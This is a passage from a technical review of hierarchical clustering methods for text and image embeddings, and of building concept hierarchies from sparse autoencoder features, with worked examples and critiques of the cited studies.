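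Suppose 12 animal words become a separate group at a distance of 0.50 and split into six birds and six mammals at 0.25. The animal group lasts from λ = 2 to λ = 4, so its stability is 12 × 2 = 24. If all the birds and mammals drop out of their groups at a distance of 0.20, or λ = 5, the two smaller groups have a total stability of 12 × 1 = 12 and the program selects "animals". If the words stay in their groups until 0.125, or λ = 8, the total is 12 × 4 = 48 and the program selects "birds" and "mammals".

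The result depends on the distance scale. If the birds and mammals drop out at a cosine distance of 0.16, their total is 27, compared with 24 for the animals, so the program selects the two smaller groups. With straight-line distances between the same vectors, the totals become 4.2 for the two smaller groups and 5.0 for the animals, so the program selects "animals". The tree is identical in both cases. As with other cuts, it is safer to keep the whole tree and note each branch's stability.

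### Documents that stay ungrouped

Ungrouped items are useful, but there can be a great many of them. *Triples and Knowledge-Infused Embeddings for Clustering and Classification of Scientific Documents* (2026) compares HDBSCAN with methods that assign every document to a group. HDBSCAN found only three to five groups. It left about 4% of documents ungrouped with one encoder's embeddings of the abstracts, and nearly 74% with another encoder's embeddings of short factual statements taken from the texts. With the first encoder's embeddings of the abstracts, k-means with six groups matched the known categories far better than HDBSCAN did, reaching an adjusted Rand index of 0.47.

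The study suggests that the document embeddings have no clear gaps between them, which would make density a poor basis for grouping. This result concerns the flat groups HDBSCAN selected, so smaller branches of its tree may still have been useful.

One can also assign the ungrouped items to groups afterwards, as *Unsupervised Document and Template Clustering using Multimodal Embeddings* (2025) does using the labels of their nearest grouped neighbours. Every item then has a group, but readers can no longer tell which items had no clear group, so those items should be marked in the record.

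### Density trees of whole text collections

Haschka and Bakarji built density trees by running DBSCAN many times on the same embeddings. Each run finds regions where at least five texts lie within a given radius. The next run uses a slightly larger radius, which lowers the density threshold, so small groups join into larger ones. Whenever the number of groups falls, the program stores a new layer of the tree.

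The study used two encoders, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral, which each produce a vector of 4,096 numbers per text. The researchers first tried cosine distance on the full vectors of the 20 Newsgroups collection, starting at a radius of 0.275 and increasing it in steps of 0.001. The branches were poorly separated and small groups did not emerge. They then reduced the vectors with PCA and used straight-line distance. The trees built from ten, five and two components had more visible branches, and all the trees they later interpreted used only two components.

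| Collection | Texts | Encoder | Starting radius | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 11,314 | Qwen3 | 0.0039 | 0.00001 |
| IMDB film reviews | 50,000 | SFR | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| AG News | 127,000 | SFR | 0.225 | 0.0005 |
| English abstracts of French theses | 180,939 | SFR | 0.23 | 0.001 |
| American University of Beirut abstracts | 15,982 | Qwen3 | 0.0045 | 0.00001 |
| TU Wien abstracts | 27,506 | Qwen3 | 0.0028 | 0.000001 |

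When comparing distances, Haschka and Bakarji searched for settings that made each tree look good. More visible branches are weak evidence of better structure, because thousands of random points on a plane also form many clumps of five by chance. They did not compare their trees with such random data. Keeping only two components also discards a lot of information, as Tsukagoshi and Sasano's scores for another encoder showed.

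Some of the larger branches do make sense. In the newsgroup tree, baseball and hockey form one branch, and religion and politics share another. In AG News, world news and sport separate early, while business overlaps with science and technology. The thesis tree separates the humanities from the natural sciences and places biology near medicine.

The smaller thesis branches are less convincing. Haschka and Bakarji found no consistent match between them and the subclasses of a standard classification of research fields. In their discussion, they write that the branches correspond "cleanly" but then treat the result as a departure from established boundaries, so the word "not" is probably missing.

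They also interpret distances between fields. In the Beirut tree, engineering joins the humanities before it joins medicine, and they connect this order with the university's liberal arts tradition. However, two fields that differ only in the third component would overlap completely in a two-component tree, so the order of these merges needs checking with more components before anyone draws conclusions about the university.

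For the two university collections, a language model, Llama 4 Scout, named every group from its abstracts. Groups with more than 1,500 abstracts did not fit in one prompt, so the program drew enough random samples of 1,500 to total three times the group's size, and a second model combined the resulting names. Naming the TU Wien tree required 62,012 text files. The names helped Haschka and Bakarji explore the trees, but large groups often got vague names such as "engineering", and the same group could get different names in different runs.

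### How the radius sweep relates to HDBSCAN

HDBSCAN already computes nearly the same hierarchy as Haschka and Bakarji's method, although they contrast the two because HDBSCAN usually returns flat groups. Cutting HDBSCAN's uncondensed tree at height ε gives exactly the groups that DBSCAN*, a variant of DBSCAN, finds with radius ε. A radius sweep therefore samples this tree at regular intervals, while HDBSCAN computes all the heights at once and needs no starting radius or step size.

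*A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection* (2019) explains that DBSCAN* leaves border items ungrouped. Border items lie near a dense region but have too few neighbours to be part of it. Ordinary DBSCAN adds them to a group. If a border item lies between two groups, it can go to either one, depending on the order in which the program visits the items. This choice may change when the radius grows, so ordinary DBSCAN doesn't guarantee that these items stay nested.

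The rule for storing layers can also miss a merge. If one increase in the radius joins two groups and creates a new one in a sparser region, the number of groups stays the same and the program doesn't store the layer. Increasing the radius in smaller steps makes this less likely, but computing the tree directly avoids the problem.

Two programs set to the same neighbour count may still give slightly different results, because one may count an item as its own neighbour and the other may not. Gagolewski notes that HDBSCAN's developers did count it, but the documentation of hdbscan, a Python library, illustrates k = 5 with five other items.

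### What the agreement scores hide

Haschka and Bakarji compared each layer of the trees with existing labels using the adjusted Rand index and normalized mutual information, which measures how much information the groups provide about the labels. For 20 Newsgroups and AG News, the scores were highest at middle levels, then fell sharply as large groups merged.

We'd expect the adjusted Rand index to peak in the middle of any tree that contains some information about the labels. Near the leaves, each topic is split among many groups, and at the root everything is in one group. The index tends to be highest when the groups are about as broad as the labels, so the position of the peak depends on how broad the chosen labels are and does not identify a natural level of meaning. A sharp fall may simply mean that a few documents between two large groups caused them to join in a single step.

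The scores also ignore every document left ungrouped at the layer being scored. Suppose a collection has 500 texts on each of two topics, and a dense layer contains one pure group of 30 texts from each topic. The adjusted Rand index is 1.00 on those 60 texts, but 0.003 if each of the other 940 texts counts as its own group. The lower score unduly penalises a method that is meant to leave items out, but the higher one doesn't show that the layer covers only 6% of the collection.

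Coverage, the share of documents grouped, changes with the radius, so different layers are scored on different documents. A curve can rise because the groups improve or because the score includes easier documents. Each score should therefore be reported with its coverage, and a second curve should use the same documents at every layer.

For the film reviews, agreement with the positive and negative labels was low at every level of the tree, though highest near the leaves. Haschka and Bakarji conclude that the encoders represent sentiment only weakly. Their test can't establish this, because they removed some components of the embeddings, and sentiment might lie in those. Training a simple classifier on the full vectors would show whether the information is missing from the embeddings or only from the tree.

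### Merging first neighbours

Density trees need a radius or a neighbour count that suits the data. Another approach records only which items are neighbours and derives larger groups from those links. *Topological Equivalence of Spectral and Density Cluster Hierarchies* (2026) gives theoretical support for this approach by showing that a hierarchy based on diffusion, or random movement along the links of a neighbour graph, can estimate the nested regions of a density tree. Different densities may require different diffusion times, so some choice of scale remains.

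*Efficient Parameter-free Clustering Using First Neighbor Relations* (Sarfraz, Sharma and Stiefelhagen, 2019) introduces FINCH, a simpler method that links each item to its nearest neighbour and makes every connected set a group, as Trost and Klakow did. FINCH then replaces each group with the average of its vectors and repeats the procedure until the next pass would put everything in one group.

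On the six words, FINCH links "sparrow" to "cat" and "jaguar" to "car". "Cat" and "dog" link to each other, as do "car" and "truck". One pass therefore gives two groups of three, animals and vehicles, with "jaguar" among the vehicles. FINCH stops there because another pass would join the two groups. The tree has no separate level for "cat" and "dog".

The method is fast because it doesn't need the distance between every pair of points. It took 54 seconds on 70,000 images of handwritten digits, compared with about 30 minutes for average linkage. With approximate neighbour search, it took 18 minutes on 8.1 million images.

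Sarfraz and colleagues describe FINCH as free of parameters, but its rule controls the sizes of the groups. Every item joins at least one other, so each pass at least halves the number of groups. Random points without clusters would give about a quarter to a third as many groups as points. On a set of 1,077 protein measurements, the first pass gave 351 groups, or 33%, and the second gave 106, or 30% of 351. These levels alone are therefore not evidence of natural groups. The published sequence ends with 8, 4 and 3 groups, but the stated rule would turn four groups into at most two. Either one of the counts is wrong or the program has an extra rule.

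Accuracy varied with the data. The scores below are normalized mutual information, from 0 to 100. The other methods received the number of groups that FINCH found, which was the true number of categories in these two collections.

| Data | FINCH | k-means | Ward | Average linkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters articles, word-frequency vectors | 44.9 | 41.8 | 38.4 | 12.4 |
| Object photographs, neural embeddings | 85.1 | 85.6 | 80.9 | 52.6 |

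FINCH did about as well as k-means, and average linkage did much worse, probably because cutting an average-linkage tree into only four or ten groups can separate a few outliers and leave most items together. The tree's branches are therefore worth inspecting before using a single cut. FINCH came close to perfect on digit images, but the features came from a network already trained on the digit labels.

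### Communities at several resolutions

FINCH depends heavily on single links. Community detection uses more neighbours and looks for groups with many links inside them. The user first connects each item to, say, its 15 nearest neighbours, then runs an algorithm such as Leiden. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, describe several ways to score a grouping, including the Constant Potts Model:

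score = Σ [links inside group c − γ × pairs of items in group c]

The resolution γ is the penalty for putting two items in the same group, so a higher value favours smaller, more tightly linked groups.

Connecting each of the six words to its two nearest neighbours gives seven links. Three connect the animals to one another, three connect "jaguar", "car" and "truck", and one connects "cat" to "jaguar".

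| Grouping | Links inside groups | Pairs inside groups | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six together | 7 | 15 | 7 − 15γ |
| Two groups of three | 6 | 6 | 6 − 6γ |
| Six single words | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two groups of three score highest when γ is between 0.11 and 1. Below 0.11, one group scores highest, and above 1, single words do. The local links therefore produce three global levels, and the middle one doesn't depend on a precise setting of γ, because it scores highest across a wide range.

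Finding the best grouping of a large graph is too slow, so Leiden searches for a good one. It moves items between groups to raise the score, then looks for well-connected parts inside each group. It treats those parts as single items and repeats the process. The older Louvain algorithm skips the search for well-connected parts. If an item that connects two parts of a group moves elsewhere, Louvain can leave the parts in one group with no link between them. In Traag and colleagues' experiments, up to 16% of Louvain's groups were disconnected. Leiden guarantees that its groups are connected.

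This guarantee applies to each run separately. Running Leiden at several resolutions doesn't guarantee a tree, because six members of a small group may end up in one larger group and four in another. One solution is to run Leiden again inside each large group. Another is to treat each small group as a single item in the next run. Both force the groups to nest, so it is worth measuring first how often groups from independent runs fail to nest. Leiden also makes random choices, and repeating each run with several seeds will show how much of the mismatch comes from chance.

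A fair comparison of clustering methods gives each method the same input. *Claim2Vec* (2026) compares seven methods, including HDBSCAN and Leiden, on embeddings of fact-checked claims, but reduces the vectors with UMAP only for HDBSCAN and one other method. A difference between the HDBSCAN and Leiden results could therefore come from UMAP.

### Splitting from the top

Hierarchical k-means first divides the whole collection into two groups. It places two centres, assigns each item to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. It then divides each group in the same way, stopping at a minimum size or a maximum depth. Using more than two centres divides each group into more than two subgroups.

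The first splits use the whole collection, so chance local patterns influence the top of the tree less than they do in single linkage. The method also doesn't need a table of the distances between all pairs of items. In McInnes and Healy's speed tests, flat k-means scaled best of the methods compared, with running time roughly proportional to the number of items.

K-means minimises squared distances to the cluster centres, so it can cut through a large group. Suppose 100 items are spread evenly from 0 to 10 on a line, and five more lie together at 14. Separating the five leaves a total squared distance of about 833. Cutting the large group at 5 and putting the five distant items with its upper half leaves only about 400. The second split is therefore better by the k-means criterion, and no later split can reunite the two halves.

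Splitting in two also causes a problem when three groups are equally distant from one another. The first split must put two of the groups together or cut through one, which adds a level that the data do not contain. Different starting centres may produce different splits. Repeating each split with several seeds, and allowing three or more branches, can reveal these cases.

### Learning the tree along with the embeddings

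The methods so far take the embeddings as given, but Wang, Haarer and colleagues (2025) train an encoder and a tree together in *Deep Taxonomic Networks for Unsupervised Hierarchical Prototype Discovery*. The tree's shape is fixed, and every group above the leaves has two children. With ten levels of splitting, the tree has 2,047 groups, including 1,024 leaves.

Each group is a bell-shaped distribution with its own centre and spread. Training adjusts the leaves directly and calculates each parent from its children. The parent's centre is a weighted average of theirs:

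μ(parent) = α μ(left) + (1 − α) μ(right)

A parent's variance includes the spread within its children and the distance between their centres. In one dimension, if two equally weighted children have centres at 0 and 4 and each has a variance of 1, their parent has its centre at 2 and a variance of 5. A parent therefore covers the regions of its children.

The network is trained to reconstruct each image from its embedding, keep embeddings close to their groups, and use all the groups. For colour photographs, the encoder is also trained to give similar embeddings to altered versions of the same image. Removing this last objective lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from 67% to 39%. Much of the performance therefore depends on learning better embeddings.

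Wang and colleagues report 68.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.0% for TreeVAE, an earlier method that also learns a tree. But TreeVAE's tree was much smaller, with only ten leaves. Wang and colleagues used the training labels to find the mix of classes in each of their 2,047 groups, then classified each image by combining the mixes for the groups it matched. Having more groups makes accurate classification easier, whether or not they form a good hierarchy.

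They also compared dendrogram purity, which measures the purity of the smallest group containing two items of the same class. Deep Taxonomic Networks scored 42.9% and TreeVAE 35.3%. The two scores aren't quite comparable, because Wang and colleagues had changed the measure to let items belong partly to many groups, while the TreeVAE figure came from its original publication.

Their test on fixed DINOv2 embeddings is more relevant to someone who already has an encoder. They trained only one layer before the tree and one after it, and compared the result with L2H-Turtle, another hierarchical method for pre-trained features.

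| Data | Method | Accuracy | Dendrogram purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Deep Taxonomic Networks | 99.1% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2H-Turtle | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Deep Taxonomic Networks | 88.7% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | L2H-Turtle | 89.6% | 80.3% |

With good embeddings, Wang and colleagues' method had similar accuracy but lower dendrogram purity, which they attribute to having about 100 times as many intermediate groups. This result gives little reason to prefer their method in such cases.

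Some groups follow appearance. One branch of vehicles separates cars partly by colour, and its parent group includes ostriches with similar silhouettes. The fixed binary shape favours balanced splits, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge may suit uneven data poorly. A tree learned this way describes the newly trained embeddings, so it can't show how an existing encoder organised its material before the training.

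### Choosing a method

HDBSCAN is a good first choice when many items may belong to no group, provided the density has gaps. Leiden suits large collections whose groups differ in density. Hierarchical k-means is useful mainly for speed. The sizes below are rough guides, since the number of dimensions and the program also matter.

| Method | Corpus size and speed | Noise | Uneven density | Can items stay ungrouped? |
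|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average linkage | Tens of thousands; needs all distances | Outliers usually join late | Keep the whole tree or cut branches at different heights | No |
| HDBSCAN | Hundreds of thousands with few dimensions; slower with many | Leaves isolated items out | Handles it well if the groups have clear gaps | Yes |
| Nested DBSCAN | One run per radius; usually slower than computing HDBSCAN's tree once | Leaves isolated items out at small radii | Needs many radii | Yes, except at the root |
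| FINCH | Millions with approximate neighbour search; very fast | Attaches every stray item to a group | Copes fairly well because it uses neighbour order | No |
| Leiden | Hundreds of thousands or more; fast once the graph exists | Can leave weakly linked items in tiny groups | Copes fairly well because items have similar numbers of links | No, but groups of one are possible |
| Hierarchical k-means | Millions; fast | Outliers can pull the centres | Can split large, loose groups | No |
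| Deep Taxonomic Networks | Tens of thousands of images; 45 minutes to 3 hours of training on one GPU | Gives uncertain items partial membership | Favours balanced splits | No |

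## Building a hierarchy from features inside a model

Most of the trees described so far give each item a single place, which doesn't suit a word with more than one meaning, such as "jaguar", or a photograph of more than one thing, such as a dog on a sofa. With a sparse autoencoder, each item can activate several features, and researchers can arrange those features, rather than the items, from general to specific.

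### From items to features

A sparse autoencoder first computes an activation for every feature i:

aᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

The common Top-K version keeps only the k largest activations and sets the others to zero. The network then rebuilds the embedding x from the features that remain:

x̂ = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the vectors wᵢ and dᵢ and the offsets b and cᵢ to bring x̂ close to x. A typical setup for image embeddings of 768 numbers has 6,144 features, of which 64 are active at a time. Training uses no labels, so researchers find out what a feature represents by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

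A photograph of an owl on a fence might activate features for owls, birds, wood and dusk. Each feature can have its own position in the hierarchy, so the photograph is no longer a leaf, as it would be in a clustering tree. "Bird" can be a feature with its own activations, whereas the group above "sparrow" and "owl" in a clustering tree only records a merge. A feature can also have several parents, so the result is a directed acyclic graph rather than a tree.

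### Counting how often the parent is active

If "bird" is more general than "owl", the bird feature should be active whenever the owl feature is. In an invented example with 100,000 images, the bird feature is active on 5,000 and feature 17 is active on 95,000.

| Child | Possible parent | Images with child | Images with both | Share of child's images with parent | Share of all images with parent |
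|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| owl | bird | 400 | 380 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| bird | owl | 5,000 | 380 | 0.08 | 0.004 |
| nest | bird | 1,000 | 600 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| owl | feature 17 | 400 | 384 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

With a threshold of 0.9, "bird" becomes a parent of "owl" but not of "nest". The first two rows show that the measure is asymmetric, unlike cosine distance. The last row is a false positive, because feature 17 is active on nearly every image and would count as a parent of almost any feature. The last column shows the difference, since owl images are 19 times as likely as other images to activate "bird" but hardly more likely to activate feature 17.

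Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, weight the count by the strength of the child's activation:

C(parent, child) = (sum of the child's activations where both are active) / (sum of all the child's activations)

If the owl feature averages 2.0 on the 380 shared images and 0.5 on the other 20, the result is 760/770 = 0.99 instead of 0.95. Weak activations, which are more likely to be accidental, therefore count for less.

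Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, build their graphs with this formula and some cleaning steps:

1. Record the activations on a large set of images, keeping the 64 largest for each image.
2. Drop features that are active on fewer than 20 of 500,000 images, because their shares are unreliable.
3. Draw an arrow from parent to child wherever C is at least 0.9.
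4. Remove top-level features with fewer than five descendants, along with any descendants that no other top-level feature needs.
5. Remove features whose children make up 5% or more of all features, since these are usually active everywhere and have no clear meaning.
6. Remove shortcuts. If "animal" leads to "bird" and "bird" to "owl", a direct arrow from "animal" to "owl" adds nothing.

Wittenmayer and colleagues compute activations for small patches of each image, not for whole images. Cows often stand in fields, so counting over whole images could make "field" a parent of "cow". Counting over patches makes this less likely. It also brings parts of objects into the hierarchy. The method is meant to place both "leatherback turtle" and "turtle shell" under "turtle". A shell is not a turtle, so an arrow in such a graph does not always mean "is a kind of".

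Wittenmayer and colleagues had people score how related pairs of features were, in a study of about 1,000 features with five raters for each. The raters scored most pairs as "mostly" or "fully" related. They did not judge which feature was more general, so Wittenmayer and colleagues gave that task to a language model, GPT-5.5. Its answers matched the direction of the arrow in 79.79% of pairs, counting only pairs whose features were consistent and related. Guessing would give 50%, so the arrows contain information about direction, but about one in five seems to point the wrong way even among these better pairs.

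### Parents that share no meaning with their children

In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) examined parent-child pairs that pass the co-activation test but make no sense. One parent, like feature 17 above, was active on 20% of all tokens and had no interpretable meaning. Another was active mainly on words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning". Two of its apparent children were narrower features about time, but a third was active on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The time feature was always active on those words too, but only weakly.

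Their remedy is a second test. They train a probe to detect when the child is active and use its weights as the direction d* of the child's concept. The score is the smaller of two dot products:

S = min(d* · d_child, d* · d_parent)

A high score requires both features to help rebuild the child's concept. The time feature scored low as a parent of the political feature and high as a parent of the other two.

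A more basic worry is that co-activation can arise from the geometry of the autoencoder. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, trained autoencoders on overlapping clusters of points in a plane, with no parent-child relations among them. For each cluster, they took the features that were active on all its points and measured how much of each neighbouring cluster activated the same features. The features of a cluster near the middle were active on 92–95% of its outward neighbour, but the neighbour's features were active on only 70–73% of the middle cluster. Such asymmetry could easily be mistaken for a hierarchy, so a co-activation graph needs to be compared with null data, just as a clustering tree does.

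In the same study, specific parents were fairly reliable for real features, but most features didn't have one. In autoencoders trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and colleagues looked for each feature's closest parent, defined as the smallest feature that covers at least 70% of the child's tokens. When that parent was active on under 1% of all tokens, 70% of the pairs were is-a relations, such as Reuters and CNN under news media. But for 87% of the features, the closest parent was active on at least 1% of all tokens.

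### Splitting and absorption

Splitting occurs when an autoencoder has separate features for, say, commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general. *A is for Absorption* (2024) detects it with a probe limited to k features. In recognising words that start with L, the probe's accuracy jumped when it could use two features instead of one, so the autoencoder had split the category. For words that start with N, one feature did about as well as two.

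Absorption stops a general feature from activating on some of the inputs it should cover. Suppose one feature is active on female names and another on the name "Lily". If f is the direction for female names and l the direction for what is particular to "Lily", the embedding of "Lily" is f + l. The autoencoder can rebuild it with two active features, or with one whose direction is f + l. Both reconstructions are exact, but the second uses only one of the k features allowed to be active. Training therefore favours a general feature that is active on every female name except "Lily". The share of "Lily" inputs that activate the general feature then falls to zero, and the graph loses the arrow between the two features. *A is for Absorption* found more absorption in wider and sparser autoencoders.

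Zhang and colleagues complicate this account. In one autoencoder, the feature that best matched words starting with S represented "s near the start" and missed 682 tokens starting with S. Of these, 306 activated a feature for the fragment "st", which also covered "estanding", a token that doesn't start with S. Nearly all the absorbing features (99.99%) neither fell within the supposed parent nor contained it, and about half of their tokens did not start with the relevant letter. In these cases, two of the model's categories overlapped, and grouping tokens by first letter, a human category, made one look like the child of the other.

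The sparsity setting also affects which arrows exist. As Zhang and colleagues let more features be active at once, the chance that the parent was active when its child was rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and then 0.99. With a threshold of 0.9, the pair would be accepted only in the last two cases. At 0.99 the parent also covers unrelated material, so the highest value isn't the best.

### Autoencoders designed to have levels

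Matryoshka autoencoders apply the idea of nested prefixes to features. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains several autoencoders at once, each containing the smaller ones. The first m₁ features have to rebuild the embedding alone, then the first m₂, and so on:

loss = Σⱼ |x − x̂(first mⱼ features)|²

If the first block has a feature for female names but none for "Lily", that feature has to be active on "Lily" too, because nothing else in the block can supply that part of the embedding. This discourages absorption but doesn't identify each feature's parent, so researchers still need a co-activation graph.

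H-SAE, short for hierarchical sparse autoencoder, builds the relation into the network. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, start from Park and colleagues' geometry, in which the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a perpendicular step. Each top-level feature has a small autoencoder attached, often with 16 sub-features. The network runs it only when the top-level feature is active, and at most one sub-feature can be active at a time:

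x̂ = Σⱼ (zⱼdⱼ + contribution of the active sub-feature of j)

The sum covers only the active top-level features, and zⱼ is the activation of feature j.

On a billion activations from Gemma 2-2B, H-SAE rebuilt the vectors better than an ordinary autoencoder and showed less absorption. It also used more similar features for the same sentence in different languages. Of the 16 features most active on an English sentence and its French translation (eight for each), an average of 8.4 were not shared, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary autoencoder. The evidence for the hierarchy itself is thinner, because Muchane and colleagues support it with examples. A marriage feature has sub-features for divorce and engagement, and a "Bay Area" feature has one for Stanford. These are sensible subtopics, but divorce is not a kind of marriage, nor is Stanford a kind of Bay Area.

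Tree SAE has more than two levels and can move features between parents. It sets a child's activation to zero whenever its parent is inactive. For each level, it trains all the features up to that level to rebuild the embedding together. It periodically reassigns unused children to parents that are often active or rebuild their inputs poorly. Cao, Nhat and colleagues tested it on the language model GPT-2 small, with 24,000 features. They checked whether both features in a parent-child pair were among the five best aligned with the child's probe direction. Far more pairs passed in Tree SAE than in the Top-K or Matryoshka autoencoders.

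Tree SAE's training encourages the alignment that the test measures, which makes this result less surprising. But the advantage also appeared when Cao, Nhat and colleagues ignored the built-in tree and found pairs by co-activation, so it isn't only an effect of how they chose the pairs. Tree SAE's main weakness is that many of its features are never active. Some of its pairs also fail the alignment test.

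### Seven requirements and their scores

Each of these studies used its own measures to evaluate its own design, but Grandien and colleagues set out seven requirements and applied the same scores to six kinds of autoencoder. In the formulas, p is a parent, c is a child, a is an activation, and ã is an activation rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In addition, e is the embedding of an input, and ē is a feature's average embedding over its 20 strongest inputs, weighted by activation.

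| Requirement | Score | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: a feature's inputs resemble one another | s_m = Σ ãᵢãⱼ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) / Σ ãᵢãⱼ, over pairs of inputs | Average cosine of two random images |
| Abstractness: the child is more specific | s_ha = 1 if s_m(p) < s_m(c), otherwise 0 | 0.5 |
| Sibling similarity: the children belong together | s_ss = average cos(ēᵢ, ēⱼ) over pairs of children | Average for all features of that autoencoder |
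| Implication: an active child has an active parent | s_ai = P(p active, given c active) | None |
| Dominance: the parent is at least as strong | s_ad = P(a_p ≥ a_c, given both active) | 0.5 |
| Refinement: an active parent usually has an active child | s_rf = P(some child active, given p active) | None |
| Correlation: parent and children grow stronger together | s_cc = rank correlation of a_p with the largest child activation, where some child is active | None |

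The last four are easier to follow with numbers. Suppose a tennis feature has two children, and five images give these activations.

| Image | Tennis | Racket | Serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

"Tennis" is active whenever a child is, so implication is 1. Refinement is 4/5 = 0.8. Dominance is 2/3 for "racket" and 0 for "serve". Over the first four images, the parent's activation falls from 5 to 2 as the strongest child's rises from 1 to 5, which gives a correlation of −1. Grandien and colleagues call this pattern soft absorption, in which the parent stays active but gets weaker as the evidence for its child gets stronger.

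Some scores need careful interpretation. The threshold of 0.9 nearly fixes the implication score in advance. The scores also leave out pairs lost to ordinary absorption, because those pairs never become arrows. Dominance compares activations fairly only if all the vectors dᵢ have the same length, since halving an activation and doubling its vector leaves the rebuilt embedding unchanged. Abstractness uses low similarity among a feature's inputs as a sign of generality, but an incoherent feature also has dissimilar inputs.

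Grandien and colleagues checked the first three scores on ImageNet's human-made hierarchy, using class membership instead of activations. By their measure, the child was more specific than the parent in 94% of parent-child pairs. This proxy works when the categories are coherent, but the check does not show how it behaves when they are not.

### What the six autoencoders produced

The six were an ordinary Top-K autoencoder, two Matryoshka variants, H-SAE, EWG-SAE and a matching-pursuit autoencoder. One Matryoshka variant nests the list of features, as described above. The other nests the number of active features, rebuilding the embedding from the 64 largest activations, then the 128 largest, and so on. EWG-SAE applies different sparsity penalties to separate groups of features. Matching pursuit picks features one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left unexplained.

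Grandien and colleagues trained each type three times on image embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2, and on image-patch activations from Gemma-4 E2B, a multimodal language model. The table gives averages for CLIP.

| Autoencoder | Features in graph | Arrows | Greatest depth | Features at level 3 or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 2,120 | 3,011 | 3.7 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 2,641 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested lists | 1,012 | 1,683 | 3.0 | 2 |
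| Matryoshka, nested activity | 3,341 | 6,170 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 5,776 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | – | – |

Nearly all the graphs are two levels deep. Matching pursuit gives an empty graph, probably because once it has chosen a specific feature, little remains for a similar general one to explain. The Top-K autoencoder, which is not specially designed for hierarchy, scored well on abstractness and sibling similarity but poorly on dominance, refinement and correlation. EWG-SAE was no better and often slightly worse.

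The Matryoshka variant with nested lists learned mostly broad features, and parents were about as specific as their children. The variant with nested activity produced the deeper graph because its specific features were often active together with general ones. In that graph, specificity rose clearly from the first level to the second but hardly at all below that. For about 1,700 features, or about half the graph, the closest sibling was active on largely the same images (an overlap above 0.5, where 1 means identical), so many of the lower levels may consist of near duplicates.

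H-SAE performed worst on meaning. Its design ensures that a child is active only when its parent is, yet its abstractness score was near zero, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. Grandien and colleagues attribute this to the children, whose most strongly activating images often had nothing in common. A living-room feature, for instance, had children with no visible connection to living rooms. High similarity between H-SAE siblings also means little without a baseline, because two random H-SAE features had an average similarity of 0.85 on CLIP, compared with 0.58 to 0.65 for the other types.

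This shows that a network can satisfy the rule "no child without its parent" with meaningless child features. It doesn't refute Muchane and colleagues, who worked with text and used thousands of top-level features, whereas Grandien and colleagues used 361.

Soft absorption appeared in every type that gave a graph. Parent and child activations were positively correlated on average, but each type had many parents whose activation fell as their children's rose. The main trends were similar for all three encoders and at different thresholds, which suggests that the training of the autoencoders causes the problem more than the embeddings do. Grandien and colleagues propose allowing more features to be active, which would make the description less sparse but the parents more consistent.

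In their deeper Matryoshka graph for CLIP, a "pool" feature has arrows to swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. CLIP probably places billiard tables close to swimming pools because its training captions use the same English word for both. This isn't detected as a mistake by any of the scores, and it isn't one if the graph is read as a description of CLIP. Elsewhere, angels appear under birds, presumably because of their wings, and eggs appear under chickens.

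Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that their scores replace human judgement with similarity between embeddings, so people still need to inspect the graphs. They also note that every graph except H-SAE's was built with the same method, which uses only conditional co-activation. Another method might extract a better hierarchy from the same features. When they tried a different similarity measure, matching pursuit produced a graph of about 500 features, but the child was more specific than its parent in only 3% of the parent-child pairs.

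### Clustering the activations directly

Clustering does not require training an autoencoder. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) clusters a model's activations one batch at a time. An activation joins the nearest existing group if it is close enough; otherwise, it becomes the exemplar of a new group. The distance limit is a chosen percentile of the distances in a sample. The process stops when a batch of 16,384 activations produces no new groups.

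Rumbelow compared these groups with autoencoder features on AxBench, a test of whether a method can find texts containing a given concept. For each of 500 concepts, both methods used 144 labelled texts to choose their best group or feature. The score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it. Clustering scored 0.937 with 5,796 groups, and the autoencoder scored 0.911 with 16,384 features. Clustering also needed about 1,000 times fewer tokens to build its groups.

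The score of 0.937 is the best from ten versions. Comparing texts with each group's exemplar instead of its average lowered it to 0.832. With averages, the simpler method beat the autoencoder at four of the five distance limits, even though the concepts came from descriptions of autoencoder features, which should have favoured the autoencoder. So the simpler method is at least competitive for finding a known concept.

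The order of the data affects the groups, because whichever activation comes first becomes the exemplar. Rumbelow rebuilt the groups with five different orders and matched them by the cosine between their averages. A score computed from a single run picks out the steadier groups:

D = log₁₀(n c²)

Here n is the number of members and c is the length of the average of their unit vectors, which is 1 if they all point the same way. Groups in the top fifth by D had average cosines of 0.80 to 0.83 with their matches, and those in the bottom fifth had 0.59 to 0.62. Autoencoders have the same problem, since a different random seed gives different features.

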